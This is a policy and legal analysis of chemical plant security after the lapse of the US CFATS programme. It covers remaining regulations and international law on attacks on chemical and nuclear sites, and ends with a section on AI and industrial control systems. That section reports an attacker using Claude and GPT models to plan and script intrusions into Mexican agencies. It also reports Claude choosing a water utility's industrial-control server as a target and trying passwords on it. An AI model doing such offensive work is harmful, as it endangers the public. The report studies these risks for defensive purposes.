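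CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says that investigators found no evidence that the intruder had copied data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. CISA had encrypted the information and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. The agency still classed the breach as a major incident because it might have affected many people and organisations, and it notified companies that someone might have seen their records. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that its parent news service first reported the intrusion in March, about three months before CISA sent the notices.

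No public evidence links the breach to an attack on a plant. An intruder able to read the records would have learned where the most dangerous sites were, what they stored and how they guarded it. Any future programme that collects such information would create the same target.

### Whether CFATS duplicated other rules and made plants safer

Chemistry World reports that Paul said CFATS duplicated the work of other agencies and burdened companies that could not afford compliance officers. The requirements overlapped somewhat, since many of the same plants also had to report their chemicals to the EPA and analyse their hazards under workplace safety rules.

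Chris Jahn, president of the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, replies in *America Can't Afford Chemical Security Gaps* (2025) that those rules guard against accidents and were never meant to stop a deliberate attacker. His distinction is sound, because an accident analysis assumes failures happen by chance. The overlap in paperwork is a good reason to let companies submit the same inventory once, but a weaker reason to abolish the only programme that dealt with attackers.

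The critics' stronger point is that the programme's effect was poorly measured. CISA said that sites had improved their security by almost 60 per cent on average to comply. However, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) and a summary in Occupational Health & Safety, *Responders Need More Data on CFATS Facilities* (2018), explain that DHS's metric did not show how much the security measures sites put in place had reduced their vulnerability. GAO asked for a better metric, which DHS had not fully produced as of April 2020. A site may have added many cameras, locks and policies without becoming much harder to attack through its network.

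The programme's own data can no longer settle the question. CISA told GAO in 2026 that it had not assessed how the lapse had affected security, and it no longer keeps the old inspection records in a form that auditors can readily use. Deliberate attacks on chemical plants are also so rare that three years without one do not confirm Paul's prediction, nor does the absence of attacks before 2023 prove that CFATS worked.

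Industry's support for the programme is some evidence that it was useful. Dow, BASF and several trade associations, including groups that represent smaller companies, asked Congress to renew it. The smaller companies' support weakens a reply Paul could make, that large companies gain from rules their smaller rivals struggle to meet. Companies also had practical reasons to want the programme renewed. Only the government can check names against the watchlist, and a single federal programme spares them different rules in each state. In early 2024, Chemistry World reported that a Nebraska legislator had already introduced a bill for a state version.

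Some argue that companies have their own incentives to maintain security, but Coyle responds that work unrelated to making and shipping products tends to slip. He notes that about 35 per cent of compliance inspections found deficiencies in security programmes that CISA had already approved, and that companies generally fixed the problems once inspectors pointed them out. This is a good argument for outside inspections, but it is less clear that it applied to computer security, since inspectors did not test the systems.

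### The position in late 2026

CFATS was still lapsed in November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. In June 2024 Representative Andrew Garbarino proposed an amendment to set aside $70 million to run the programme, but Congress has not restored the legal authority to enforce it. Garbarino now chairs the House homeland security committee, and Paul chairs its Senate counterpart, which a new bill would normally have to pass through.

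The main federal substitute is ChemLock, a voluntary CISA programme that offers advice, training and exercises to any site with dangerous chemicals. Murray wrote in 2023 that it was "in no way a replacement for CFATS", and it has shrunk since. CISA had 214 people available for chemical security work in September 2024 and 52 a year later, excluding staff on leave before their departure. GAO reports that CISA has stopped most on-site ChemLock assessments and limited its help with cyber incidents. Companies told GAO they no longer knew whom to call.

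GAO recommended in September 2026 that CISA find a voluntary way for companies to have staff checked against the watchlist. The old checks had cost about $500,000 a year. CISA refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and said its existing services were enough. The agency had drafted a new assessment of risks to the chemical sector in February 2025, but it was on hold pending a White House review of infrastructure policy. The last such assessment dates from 2015.

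The lapse also ended the requirement that CFATS sites have procedures for reporting significant cyber incidents to CISA. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many companies in all critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA issues a final rule. The agency's 2024 draft used CFATS to define some of the chemical companies it would cover, with the EPA's list of hazardous sites as a possible substitute. CISA missed the law's October 2025 deadline and was still working on the rule in the summer of 2026.

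Companies can also share threat information voluntarily. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits when they do, but it has lapsed twice since autumn 2025. In September 2026 both houses of Congress passed a stopgap bill extending it into early December (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Paul has held up a longer renewal of this law too, because he wants it to address concerns about free speech.

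### The rules that remain

Three sets of federal rules still cover many of the plants that CFATS regulated or exempted.

| Rules | Sites covered | Deliberate computer sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Management Program (EPA) | Sites with large amounts of listed toxic or flammable chemicals | No specific duty, though accident safeguards can limit the harm |
| Process safety management (Occupational Safety and Health Administration, OSHA) | Workplaces with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals | No specific duty, though engineering standards may bring it in |
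| Maritime security rules (US Coast Guard) | Port facilities, including some chemical plants and terminals | Yes, since July 2025 |

Besides the worst-case estimate, the Risk Management Program requires a company to analyse its hazards, maintain its equipment and plan for emergencies. The company does not have to consider intruders, but a well-maintained relief valve or a rehearsed emergency plan can reduce the harm whatever the cause.

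Successive administrations have rewritten the programme. In 2017 the Obama administration told chemical, paper and petroleum manufacturers to consider safer technology, and required independent audits in some cases. The first Trump administration rescinded much of this in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and extended it in 2024, as Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) recounts. Many of the 2024 provisions apply from May 2027, including backup power for the instruments that detect a release and investigations into the root causes of accidents.

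On 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed weakening the 2024 rule to reduce the burden on companies and bring the programme closer to OSHA's rules (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final version by the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The 2024 rule's safer-technology provisions matter for sabotage, although the EPA wrote them with accidents in mind. If a plant switches to a less dangerous chemical or stores less of it, an intruder has less to release and cannot reverse the change through a computer.

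In October the EPA also delayed a Clean Water Act requirement. Sites that are near navigable water and could cause substantial harm now have until June 2030, three years longer than before, to submit plans for responding to a worst-case discharge, according to National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026).

OSHA's process safety rules, in force since 1992, require employers to analyse hazards, manage changes to equipment and train staff. They do not mention cyberattacks, but they require equipment to follow recognised good engineering practice, and OSHA has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice for safety instrumented systems. The 2016 edition of that standard calls for a security assessment, so an OSHA inspector could in principle object if a plant had never done one. This indirect enforcement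 of computer security would cover only the safety system.

The Coast Guard's rules deal with the threat most directly. A regulation that took effect in July 2025 requires port facilities to report cyber incidents, train their staff and appoint a cybersecurity officer. They have until July 2027 to submit a cybersecurity plan covering operational technology as well as office computers. A chemical terminal on a harbour will therefore have stricter duties than an identical one inland, although in many places the danger to neighbours would justify the reverse.

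### The European Union's two directives

The EU has one law on chemical accidents and another on computer security. The Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976, covers about 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Operators must have a policy for preventing major accidents. Sites with the largest quantities must also write a safety report and an emergency plan, and authorities normally inspect them every year. The directive does not specifically require protection against cyberattacks, but countries can go further. Under Germany's version, operators must consider interference by unauthorised people.

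The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires companies in many sectors, including chemical manufacture and distribution, to manage the risks to their networks. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The directive divides companies into two groups, and most chemical companies are in the less strictly supervised one, which authorities generally investigate only when they have evidence that a company has broken the rules. National regulators can fine these companies up to €7 million or 1.4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

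On paper, this gives European chemical companies a duty that most inland American plants now lack. But NIS2 generally applies only to companies with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover, so a small company with a dangerous storage tank can be covered by Seveso III but not by NIS2. CFATS selected sites by the chemicals they held, which fits the danger better. Enforcement of NIS2 also began late. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and the following month the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully.

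## The law on attacks that release hazardous substances

Chemical security rules such as CFATS and NIS2 govern how companies protect their sites. International law also restricts attacks on these sites by people and governments, and it protects nuclear power stations much more than chemical plants. Treaties limit attacks on nuclear power stations in war and make sabotaging them a crime in peacetime. No treaty does this specifically for chemical plants, so general rules apply instead. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether releasing a plant's contents to kill people amounts to using a chemical weapon.

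### Power stations and chemical plants in wartime

The law of armed conflict rests largely on the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and two protocols that states added in 1977. The first, Additional Protocol I, covers wars between states. Its Article 56 forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations if an attack may release the "dangerous forces" inside and cause severe losses among civilians. The ban applies even if the site is a military objective, which an enemy could normally attack because it contributes to military action. It also covers other military objectives at or near the site, such as an ammunition store beside a reactor, if hitting them could cause such a release.

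A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support" of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Even then, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Dangerous forces* (2022), nuclear power plants are civilian objects, and an attacker who doubts whether one is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not. The protocol also forbids reprisals against these sites. Some parties have not accepted the full text. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that it could not promise absolute protection to installations that might help an enemy's war effort.

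Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) that the word "namely" before the three kinds of site makes the list exhaustive. Uranium enrichment plants, research reactors, chemical works, refineries and chlorine stores therefore fall outside Article 56. Danger alone doesn't explain why the list covers only those three kinds, since the chemical leak at Bhopal, seven years after states adopted the protocol, killed far more people in its first days than any accident at a nuclear power station has.

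Additional Protocol II, which covers some civil wars, protects the same three kinds of site in its Article 15 and allows no exceptions.

Several states that have recently fought over nuclear sites never joined Protocol I. The United States signed but did not ratify it, and Israel is not a party, according to *Legal aspects of attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities* from the German peace research institute IFSH. Iran also signed without becoming a party, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor*. For these states the main source of law is custom, meaning rules that arise from states' consistent practice and bind them without a treaty. Rule 42 of the Red Cross study of customary law (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) states the relevant custom, that an attacker must take "particular care" to avoid releasing dangerous forces from dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. The rule applies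 in both international and civil wars, but it is weaker than Article 56 because an attacker who takes enough care may still attack.

The study's commentary on Rule 42 adds that the same considerations should apply to chemical plants and refineries. This extension is sensible, but the rule itself does not mention them. In practice, whether an attack on a chemical plant is lawful depends on the general rules of targeting. An attacker may aim only at military objectives, must take feasible precautions, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A factory that makes explosives for an army may therefore be a lawful target, while one that makes only pesticide normally is not.

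If the factory is a lawful target, planners must weigh the expected harm from the toxic cloud against the military gain, which requires an estimate of deaths. At Graniteville, a worst-case population count would have exceeded the actual death toll more than ten-thousandfold, so two planners using different methods could reach opposite conclusions about the same tank. In *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Canadian legal researcher Janakan Muthukumar raises a similar problem for nuclear sites. He argues that uncertainty about the harm makes it more important to verify the target, look for alternatives and call off an attack whose risk nobody can responsibly assess.

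States also disagree about which harms to count. Under American military doctrine, quoted in *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* (2026), planners can ignore "remote harms". Harm from a toxic cloud that drifts into the next town would be hard to call remote, but a government might apply the term to deaths from lung disease ten years later. Such deaths may have made up most of the toll at Bhopal.

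Protocol I also forbids methods of warfare that may be expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and the drafters generally understood "long-term" to mean decades. Contamination from a wrecked reactor could last that long, but chlorine disperses within hours or days, so a chlorine release that killed thousands of people might not break this rule.

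In April 1999, NATO bombed a petrochemical complex, a refinery and a fertiliser factory in Pančevo, Serbia, and toxic chemicals escaped. In one of the few official reviews of an attack on chemical plants, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined the damage under the environmental and proportionality rules. In 2000, it recommended that the prosecutor not open an investigation.

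### How states argue over Zaporizhzhia and Iran

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Protocol I, according to the American law journal Just Security, so Article 56 binds both at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Russian forces seized the plant, Europe's largest, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. It generates no power but needs electricity to cool its fuel, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). Because the plant generates no power, neither side could rely on the exception for a station that powers military operations.

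Neither Russia nor Ukraine claims a right to attack the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Each accuses the other of attacking it, so their dispute is mainly about facts, and no neutral body rules on them. In November 2026 drones killed a worker from the plant and another from a nearby thermal power station. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, blamed Ukraine, but the IAEA named no attacker (Katola, 2026, *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work*). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said that the agency is a technical body and can comment only on what it can verify independently, according to the Iranian news site Javan Online (2026), which cites Russia's Interfax agency.

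UA.News' *A transformer was destroyed again near the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* reports that 63 countries backed a resolution at the IAEA's 2026 general conference calling for Russian forces to leave the plant and for Ukraine to regain full control of it.

The most persistent danger at Zaporizhzhia has been the loss of outside electricity. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its only remaining external power line, reportedly because of military activity. The plant had to rely on its diesel generators for the 28th time since the war began, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Four of the 19 generators started automatically, and staff later shut down two to save fuel. The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days. The agency was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire so that engineers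 could repair the line. Five days earlier, shelling had destroyed a backup transformer that engineers had repaired during the eighth ceasefire.

Article 56 deals poorly with danger that builds up over repeated attacks. It forbids an attack on a nearby military objective only if that attack may cause a release and severe civilian losses. A single strike on a power line rarely meets that test, because the generators are still available and fuel in reactors that shut down years ago produces relatively little heat. But repeated strikes wear down the backup equipment and the staff. Muthukumar therefore proposes a strong presumption against attacking cooling systems, emergency power and outside power connections at the most dangerous nuclear sites. He regards this as a reading of existing law, although states would have to adopt it for it to have much effect.

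The dispute over attacks on Iran's nuclear sites has been about law as well as facts. Israel attacked the sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Both countries began a new war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Article 56 did not protect the enrichment sites, because they generate no electricity and none of the three states is a party to the protocol. According to Just Security, the customary rules of targeting still apply in full.

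Israel and the United States justify the attacks as a way to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, which Iran denies seeking. *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, which sets out a legal case for the 2026 campaign, also cites attacks by Iran's allies on American personnel. Zwanenburg considers that a site could be a lawful target on these grounds only if it was actually developing nuclear weapons, and that the attacker would still have to take into account the harm from any release. He mentions reports that Israel at first avoided striking Fordow for fear of fallout. After the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA reported contamination inside the Natanz site but no rise in radiation outside it.

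Whether a state's attack on a particular building was lawful is a separate question from whether the state had a right to use force at all. IFSH argues that both Israel and the United States violated the UN Charter. In an open letter, *Striking Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), international lawyers recall that the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement condemned Israel's June attack and warned of the risk of a radioactive release.

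Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power plant, raises a different legal question from the enrichment sites. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told AFP in April 2026 that an attack on the plant would be a war crime (*Attack on Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant would be a 'war crime'*, 2026). He based this on the ban on attacking civilian facilities, which binds all three countries, and his argument does not depend on Article 56. He would be right if the plant served only civilians, but his claim would be much harder to sustain if the plant supplied a substantial military user.

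Military strikes landed within metres of Bushehr in 2026 but did not hit the reactor, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fraying norm keeping nuclear reactors off limits*. An analysis in Iran Daily notes that neither the United States nor Israel said it had targeted the plant, and that the impacts may have been fragments from attacks on nearby military sites. It adds that the reactors Israel bombed earlier in Iraq, Syria and Iran held no nuclear material at the time. This record suggests that even states outside Protocol I treat fuelled power reactors differently from other targets, though perhaps more from caution about fallout than from a sense of legal duty.

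Iran wants a stricter rule. In June 2026 it counted 17 American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities and called for "zero tolerance" and binding norms, according to *Iran demands ‘zero-tolerance’ on nuclear strikes, cites 17 US-Israeli attacks* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. It repeated the call at the IAEA in September. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects normal IAEA inspections under abnormal conditions* reports that by November Iran was also arguing that normal inspections could not resume under the conditions the attacks had created. An absolute ban would be simpler to apply than Article 56, but governments that suspect a neighbour of building a weapon have an obvious reason to reject it. Some states have accepted narrower bans. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of them every year, and the Pelindaba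 Treaty forbids its African members to attack nuclear installations in their region.

### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

All these wartime rules depend on the meaning of "attack", which Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The most detailed effort to apply that definition to cyber operations is *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, edited by Michael Schmitt. Two groups of experts wrote its 154 rules, which are influential but not legally binding.

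Under Rule 92 of the manual, a cyber operation is an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The test is based on expected consequences, so it does not matter whether the attacker uses code or explosives. An intrusion meant to release chlorine over a town is an attack even if a relief valve or an alert operator prevents the release.

An operation that only disables a plant's safety instrumented system (SIS) is harder to classify, because nobody is hurt unless something later goes wrong. If the intruder also plans to cause that later failure, the two steps together are an attack. If the intruder only wants the option of causing it, many lawyers would say that no attack has happened yet. The Tallinn experts disagreed about when loss of function alone counts as damage, and most of them said it does only if the repair requires replacing physical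 parts. The ICRC takes the broader view that disabling a system can be enough. Protocol I also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks, and leaving a chemical plant without its SIS is hard to reconcile with that duty.

Rule 140 of the manual covers dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, and restates a duty from Rule 80 of the first edition, *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*. It follows the customary rule rather than the stricter Article 56 of Protocol I, so it requires particular care during a cyberattack but does not forbid one outright. States that have joined the Protocol are still bound by Article 56. In the experts' example, a state uses malware to take a nuclear power plant off the grid without giving enough attention to whether the core will stay cool. That would break the rule even if the plant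 was a lawful target.

Rule 140, like Article 56, does not cover chemical plants or refineries. The experts left them out deliberately and referred readers to the general rules of targeting.

A cyberattack may sometimes be more lawful than a physical attack. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* argues that planners should look for ways to stop a power plant from supplying the military without destroying it, perhaps by cyber means, and that this matters most at the Bushehr nuclear plant. Muthukumar likewise thinks the duty to take precautions favours reversible measures. This reasoning is sound for a transmission line, but applying it to a reactor is riskier because an intruder who shuts the reactor down cannot be sure that its cooling and backup power will work, and may have accidentally interfered with them.

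### Whether a plant's own chemicals can be a chemical weapon

Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It forbids members to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so it applies in peace as well as in war. Members must also make the same acts crimes for people on their territory.

The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It treats any such chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Under this definition, chlorine is a chemical weapon when it is loaded into a barrel bomb but not when a water works holds it to treat water.

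This wording strongly supports treating a deliberate plant release as use of a chemical weapon. According to Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?*, chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it as a method of warfare, an act of terrorism or another deliberate act intended to harm or kill. The convention covers toxic chemicals separately from the munitions that carry them, so a release can qualify without a shell or a bomb. It also covers them regardless of whether they are produced in "facilities, in munitions or elsewhere". Someone who opens a tank to gas a town is using the chemical's toxicity to kill, as they would be if they dropped it from a helicopter.

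The opposing argument is that the owner's purpose determines whether a chemical is a weapon. The owner made or bought the chemical for industry, held a quantity suited to that use and never meant to hurt anyone, while the intruder never possessed it. If an outsider's intention could turn the stock into a weapon, a tank farm might become a chemical arsenal without its owner's knowledge, and the convention's duties to declare and destroy weapons would make no sense there. States also already have rules for attacks on dangerous installations, and when they drafted Protocol I they chose to leave chemical plants out of the strictest one. Reading the same protection into a disarmament treaty could look like reversing that choice. The committee that reviewed the bombing of Pančevo treated it as a question of targeting, which gives this argument some support.

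The first case seems stronger where the attacker's aim is to poison people. The convention bans use separately from possession, so a state can break the ban without owning the chemical. Only the part released needs to count as a weapon. Pančevo is consistent with this, because NATO's stated aim was to destroy the plants, and the escape of chemicals was a side effect. An attacker who wants to stop production and accepts that some gas will escape is not using the gas as a weapon, though the attack may still be illegal for other reasons. No international court appears to have decided the point, and a state accused of such an attack would contest it.

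*Bond v. United States* (2014) is some indication of how a national court might treat a chemical release caused by a cyberattack. The US Supreme Court refused to apply the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention to a woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's car and door handle. The majority described the statute's core concerns as war, assassination and terrorism. A release intended to kill the people in a neighbourhood is far closer to those than to a domestic assault.

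If a release counts as use of a chemical weapon, the victim state can ask the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to investigate and send help. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court separately makes it a war crime to employ poison or poisonous gases, according to a review of these rules by Finabel (2024), a European military cooperation body. A prosecutor would have to prove the attacker's intent, and a computer intrusion may leave poor evidence of it, as in the Triton case.

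### Saboteurs in peacetime

The UN Charter forbids states at peace to use force against each other. Governments usually judge a cyber operation by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. By that test, an operation that causes a deadly release is a use of force. It may also be an armed attack, which gives the victim state a right to defend itself. Some of the Tallinn experts thought that even Stuxnet was an armed attack. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* adds that a severely destructive operation violates the other state's sovereignty, but that the law on subtler operations is far from settled. It is therefore unclear whether a state violates sovereignty by disabling a safety system and leaving the plant running.

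Two treaties closely fit the case of an individual who sabotages a nuclear site. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism (2005) covers anyone who unlawfully and intentionally uses or damages a nuclear facility in a way that releases radioactive material or risks doing so. Facilities include reactors and plants that store or process radioactive material. The person must intend to cause death or serious injury, to cause substantial damage to property or the environment, or to compel somebody to act. The convention also covers credible threats. It doesn't mention computers, but its wording doesn't require the saboteur to be on site.

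The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dealt mainly with material in international transport. In 2005 states agreed to an amendment, in force since 2016, that extends it to nuclear facilities. The amended convention makes it an offence to interfere with the operation of a nuclear facility while knowing that this is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage through radiation. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the intruder wanted that result. "Interfering with the operation" also describes a computer intrusion better than "damages" does. The amendment also requires states to protect their sites against sabotage, and IAEA guidance helps them do so.

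Under both treaties, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite or prosecute them. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention generally does not apply to a crime confined to one country, but the amended physical protection convention does not have this limit. Both treaties exclude the actions of armed forces in war, as well as what a state's military does on official duty in peacetime, so far as other international law governs it. It is less clear whether the peacetime exclusion would protect civilian intelligence officers or the staff of a research institute.

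For a chemical plant, the nearest equivalent is the Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997, which covers bombs and also devices that can kill by releasing toxic chemicals or radiation. The attacker must deliver, place, discharge or detonate such a device in or against a public place, government building, transport system or "infrastructure facility", which the convention describes as one that provides services to the public, such as water or energy. A waterworks therefore qualifies, but a private pesticide factory may not. It is also doubtful that malware counts as a lethal device, though a prosecutor might argue that the intruder had turned the plant itself into one.

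Russia proposed a separate treaty on chemical terrorism in 2016. Other governments replied that the Chemical Weapons Convention and existing UN resolutions were enough, and the proposal stalled. Their answer is convincing only if an attack that releases chemicals from a plant counts as use of a chemical weapon.

Computer-crime treaties apply to both kinds of site and are the easiest to use because they focus on the intrusion. A prosecutor would not need to show what the intruder meant to release or whether anything escaped. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalise unauthorised access and interference with data or systems. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, contains similar offences and aims for wider membership. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state joins. Both treaties also help police obtain electronic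 evidence from abroad. Human rights groups objected to the UN convention for this reason, fearing that repressive governments would use it to pursue critics.

These treaties contain little on the consequences of an intrusion. The UN convention allows states to treat an attack on critical systems as an aggravating circumstance but leaves the sentence to them. Someone who gassed a town by hacking its chemical plant would face the same basic offence as someone who broke into a shop's payroll system, so national laws on murder or terrorism would have to account for the difference in harm.

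### The same release by three attackers

If an intruder works through a network to defeat every protection layer at a site and causes a release that kills people living nearby, which law applies depends on who did it, why, and what kind of site it was.

| Attacker | Chemical plant | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A state at war with the host country | Lawful only if the plant was a military objective, the expected civilian harm was not excessive and the attacker took precautions. Probably use of a chemical weapon if the aim was to poison people. | Article 56 forbids it in almost every case if the attacker has joined Protocol I. Other states must take particular care and follow the general rules. |
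| A state at peace with the host country | An illegal use of force, unless the attacker was lawfully defending itself. Probably use of a chemical weapon if the aim was to poison people. | An illegal use of force, with the same exception. The nuclear treaties may not reach military personnel. |
| A criminal group seeking a ransom | Computer crime, extortion and homicide under national law. The Terrorist Bombings Convention is a doubtful fit. | The same national crimes, plus an offence under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention if the group damaged the facility to force a payment. |

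The type of site matters least in the middle row, because the ban on force protects a chemical plant as fully as a reactor. The difference between the two is largest in wartime. A state party to Protocol I that wanted to stop a reactor from powering a weapons factory would have to show that there was no other feasible way. To attack a chemical plant supplying the same factory, it would only have to show that the civilian harm was not excessive, a judgement it would make itself using very uncertain figures.

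A ransomware gang that encrypts computers at random, as many do, may not know that it has disturbed a reactor. It would then lack the intention or knowledge that the nuclear treaties require, and prosecutors would have to rely on computer crime and national law instead. The gang could meet that requirement if it learned that it had reached a reactor and threatened a release unless the operator paid.

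If a government instructed, directed or controlled the group behind what looks like a crime, the release counts as the government's own act, and the law in one of the first two rows applies instead. Proving that link is often the hardest part, as the claims and denials over attacks on water systems show. The treaties also don't guarantee a trial. Russia's constitution, for instance, bars extraditing Russian citizens, so an American indictment like the one over Triton may never lead to an arrest.

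## AI models and industrial control systems: incidents and tests

Prosecutors often cannot reach the people behind an intrusion, so protection depends largely on how hard the attack is to carry out. Sabotaging a facility requires access to its network, control of its operational technology (OT), and enough process knowledge to use that control to cause a release. AI models have helped an intruder look for a way into a water utility's OT, and in laboratories they have taken control of industrial equipment. There is much less evidence that they can supply the process knowledge.

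### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for much of the technical work. The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help analyse the intrusion at the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these items, most of them malicious scripts that the models wrote.

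Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, while the GPT models processed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The main tool was a program of about 17,000 lines, which Claude kept repairing as parts failed. Dragos found no new techniques, only publicly documented ones, but estimates that the models did in hours what would traditionally take days or weeks.

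The attacker showed no interest in operational technology (OT) at first. After getting into the utility's office network in January, they asked Claude to survey it, and Claude found a server that linked the network to industrial equipment. Although nobody had told it anything about industrial systems, Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and studied ways of getting in. It then tried many passwords, all of which failed. Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT.

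Help Net Security overstates the model's contribution when it argues that a model able to recognise such a server and explain its importance supplies exactly what attackers have lacked. By the article's own argument, what attackers lack is engineering knowledge. Recognising that a server leads to the pumps is a much smaller achievement, and any engineer who works on industrial networks could have told the attacker the same. Dragos does not describe Claude working out what the pumps did or how the water system could fail. Claude did give the attacker a new target, because the attacker had come for data and ended up trying to reach the controls of a city's water supply.

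Dragos warns against exaggerating the case. It has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it thinks current models offer no new abilities specific to OT. It also concludes that passwords and firewalls will become less effective on their own and that utilities need to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos sells such monitoring, and a decent password was enough protection at Monterrey, but the advice is still reasonable because many utilities lack even a decent password.

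### AI-written scripts and Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, about three weeks after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring software, against Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in the United States. The scripts can read and change what is stored on a controller. The agencies list the chemical industry among the six most targeted sectors, along with water, energy, manufacturing, food and commercial facilities.

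The agencies call this an active threat and say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools, but they give little evidence that outsiders could check. The main text of the advisory names no attacker, victim or incident, and does not explain how the agencies know that a model wrote the scripts. The consultancy 1898 & Co. points out that the advisory also names no new vulnerability, because its subject is a change in what attackers can do. The warning still deserves some weight, because five agencies signed it and they may have good reasons for secrecy. It is better evidence of preparation than of harm, since the agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and testing their tools for later use, and describe damage only as something that could follow.

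The agencies list safety controllers among the targeted equipment and warn that an intruder could manipulate emergency shutdown systems. Their list covers almost the whole product range, so it is weak evidence that the attackers were specifically looking for another safety instrumented system (SIS) to attack, as the group behind Triton did. If they were, this would be the most worrying part of the advisory. The agencies do not report that anyone has altered a safety controller.

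Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) says the activity is probably linked to the suspected Iranian attacks on water systems, but the agencies do not make that connection in the advisory. The article also quotes Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, as saying the main lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems, whether a person or an AI writes their scripts.

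No publicly known case connects AI to physical damage at an industrial site. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that nobody has publicly blamed AI for the attacks on American water utilities, or for one that stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) describes the disruption from the recent attacks as limited.

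### Cooling Tower and the office network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system and includes some ordinary office IT. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers models released up to February 2026. The most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt got past the third.

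In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack OT.

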